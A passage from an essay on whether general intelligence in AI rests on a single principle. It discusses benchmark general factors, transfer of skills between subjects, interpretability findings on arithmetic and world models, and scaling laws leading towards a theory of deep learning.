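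Byrnes and Sutskever would say that scale makes up for a missing principle. A model that trains on 300,000 childhoods' worth of language can do a lot even if it doesn't learn as well as a child does. If they are right, someone should eventually find a method that needs far less data and computing.

Byrnes's predictions are useful here because several of them include numbers. If a new kind of AI reaches human level after training from scratch on about one graphics card, then there was a much better algorithm to find, and today's models have been making up for the lack of it. If a language model founds and runs a billion-dollar company with no human help, Byrnes is wrong about what such models can do, and the case for learning at scale becomes much stronger, especially if the developers did nothing to prepare the model for that industry. If neither happens and models keep improving one subject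 at a time, that would support the view that there is no general principle.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle to looking for a better algorithm. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is a guess, it performs about 3 × 10^23 in ten years of childhood (about 3 × 10^8 seconds). In 2025 that much computing cost very roughly $200,000, so many laboratories can afford an experiment of that size. The period that Byrnes gave for the discovery ends in 2050. If laboratories keep trying until then and find nothing, it will be harder to believe that the algorithm is simple.

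### One general factor in the scores?

If AI systems owed their abilities to one principle, we might expect their scores on different tests to rise and fall together, and they do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, even assumes it. Each model has a single capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

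A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model two units above that level should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a large general factor in benchmark scores and a smaller one that he named after Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. The newest models show a similar difference. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but it scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable scores 167.

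Thomson's model is a warning against reading too much into a general factor, and with language models there is an even simpler reason for caution. Newer models usually have more computing power and data behind them, which helps with everything. Suppose a model's score on each test is c + s, where c depends on its training budget and s is a separate skill that only this test requires. Across many models, the correlation between two tests is then

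variance of c / (variance of c + variance of s)

If budgets differ widely, c might have a variance of 9 and s a variance of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models with similar budgets, the variance of c might be only 1, the same as that of s, and the correlation falls to 0.5. A thousand unrelated skills would therefore produce a strong general factor if developers improved them all at the same time.

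A better test is to train a model in one subject and see whether it improves in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models given extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained one model on the same mathematics problems in two different ways. When it learned by trial and reward, its improvement carried over fairly well to other subjects, but when it imitated worked solutions, it often got worse at those subjects. This result gives some support to Sutton's preference for learning from experience, and it suggests that a principle of intelligence would have to explain when skills transfer.

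### What researchers find inside the models

Interpretability researchers study how trained networks produce their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another calculates from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

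This example fits Minsky's view, because neither pathway can add by itself. But the model also uses the mechanism for last digits in quite different settings, such as working out the year a journal volume appeared. It also shares ideas between languages. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active, and other parts of the network put the answer into the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore be more unified than small ones, though the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

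*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) found less unity in how models do arithmetic. The models studied relied on what the paper calls a "bag of heuristics": many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. No single neuron is reliable, but together they usually favour the right number.

A network can also predict extremely well without finding the principle behind its data, much as astronomers before Newton could predict where Mars would be without knowing why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict their positions accurately. If it had discovered gravitation, it should have needed only a little more training to work out the forces on the planets, but it got them wrong. The formula that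 best described its answers was a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

At least for the models researchers have examined so far, these findings count against Ruthenis's expectation that training will assemble a single core of general intelligence, but not against a simple principle of learning. Legg's theorem implies that a powerful predictor must be complicated, and one training method can produce both shared mechanisms and bags of heuristics.

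### Towards a theory of deep learning

The training method is therefore a more promising place to look for a principle, and researchers have found some simple laws there. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for how well a language model predicts text:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average error, N is the number of adjustable connections, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For 70 billion connections and 1.4 trillion tokens, the error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making N and D ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and reduces the error to about 1.81. No amount of training removes the 1.69, but the rest falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

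A smooth law of this kind might seem to show that a single process is at work. But Eric Michaud and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a great many separate skills could produce one too. Suppose there are endlessly many skills, and the need for the k-th most common one arises with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails whenever it needs one of the others, and the frequency of those failures is proportional to

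1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + … ≈ 1/n

The error halves each time the number of skills doubles, and the curve looks smooth even if the model acquires each skill suddenly. The scaling laws are therefore compatible with both a unified mind and a collection of separate skills.

Other parts of the theory already help engineers. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how training settings should change as a network gets wider. In 2022 they chose settings for a model with 6.7 billion connections by experimenting on one with only 40 million, which took far less computation than experimenting on the large model. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argue that results like these are beginning to form a theory, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". They expect it to describe training in terms of overall quantities,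 as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every molecule, and to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

Learning mechanics might do for AI what Carnot's principle did for engines, but it would mainly be a theory of training. The same laws should apply to a network that only sorts photographs, which nobody considers generally intelligent. To explain general intelligence, a theory would have to predict from a network's design, data and training which unfamiliar problems it can solve. Predicting its average error isn't enough, because two networks might predict the same orbits equally well even if only one had learned the law of gravitation and could use it to work out the tides.
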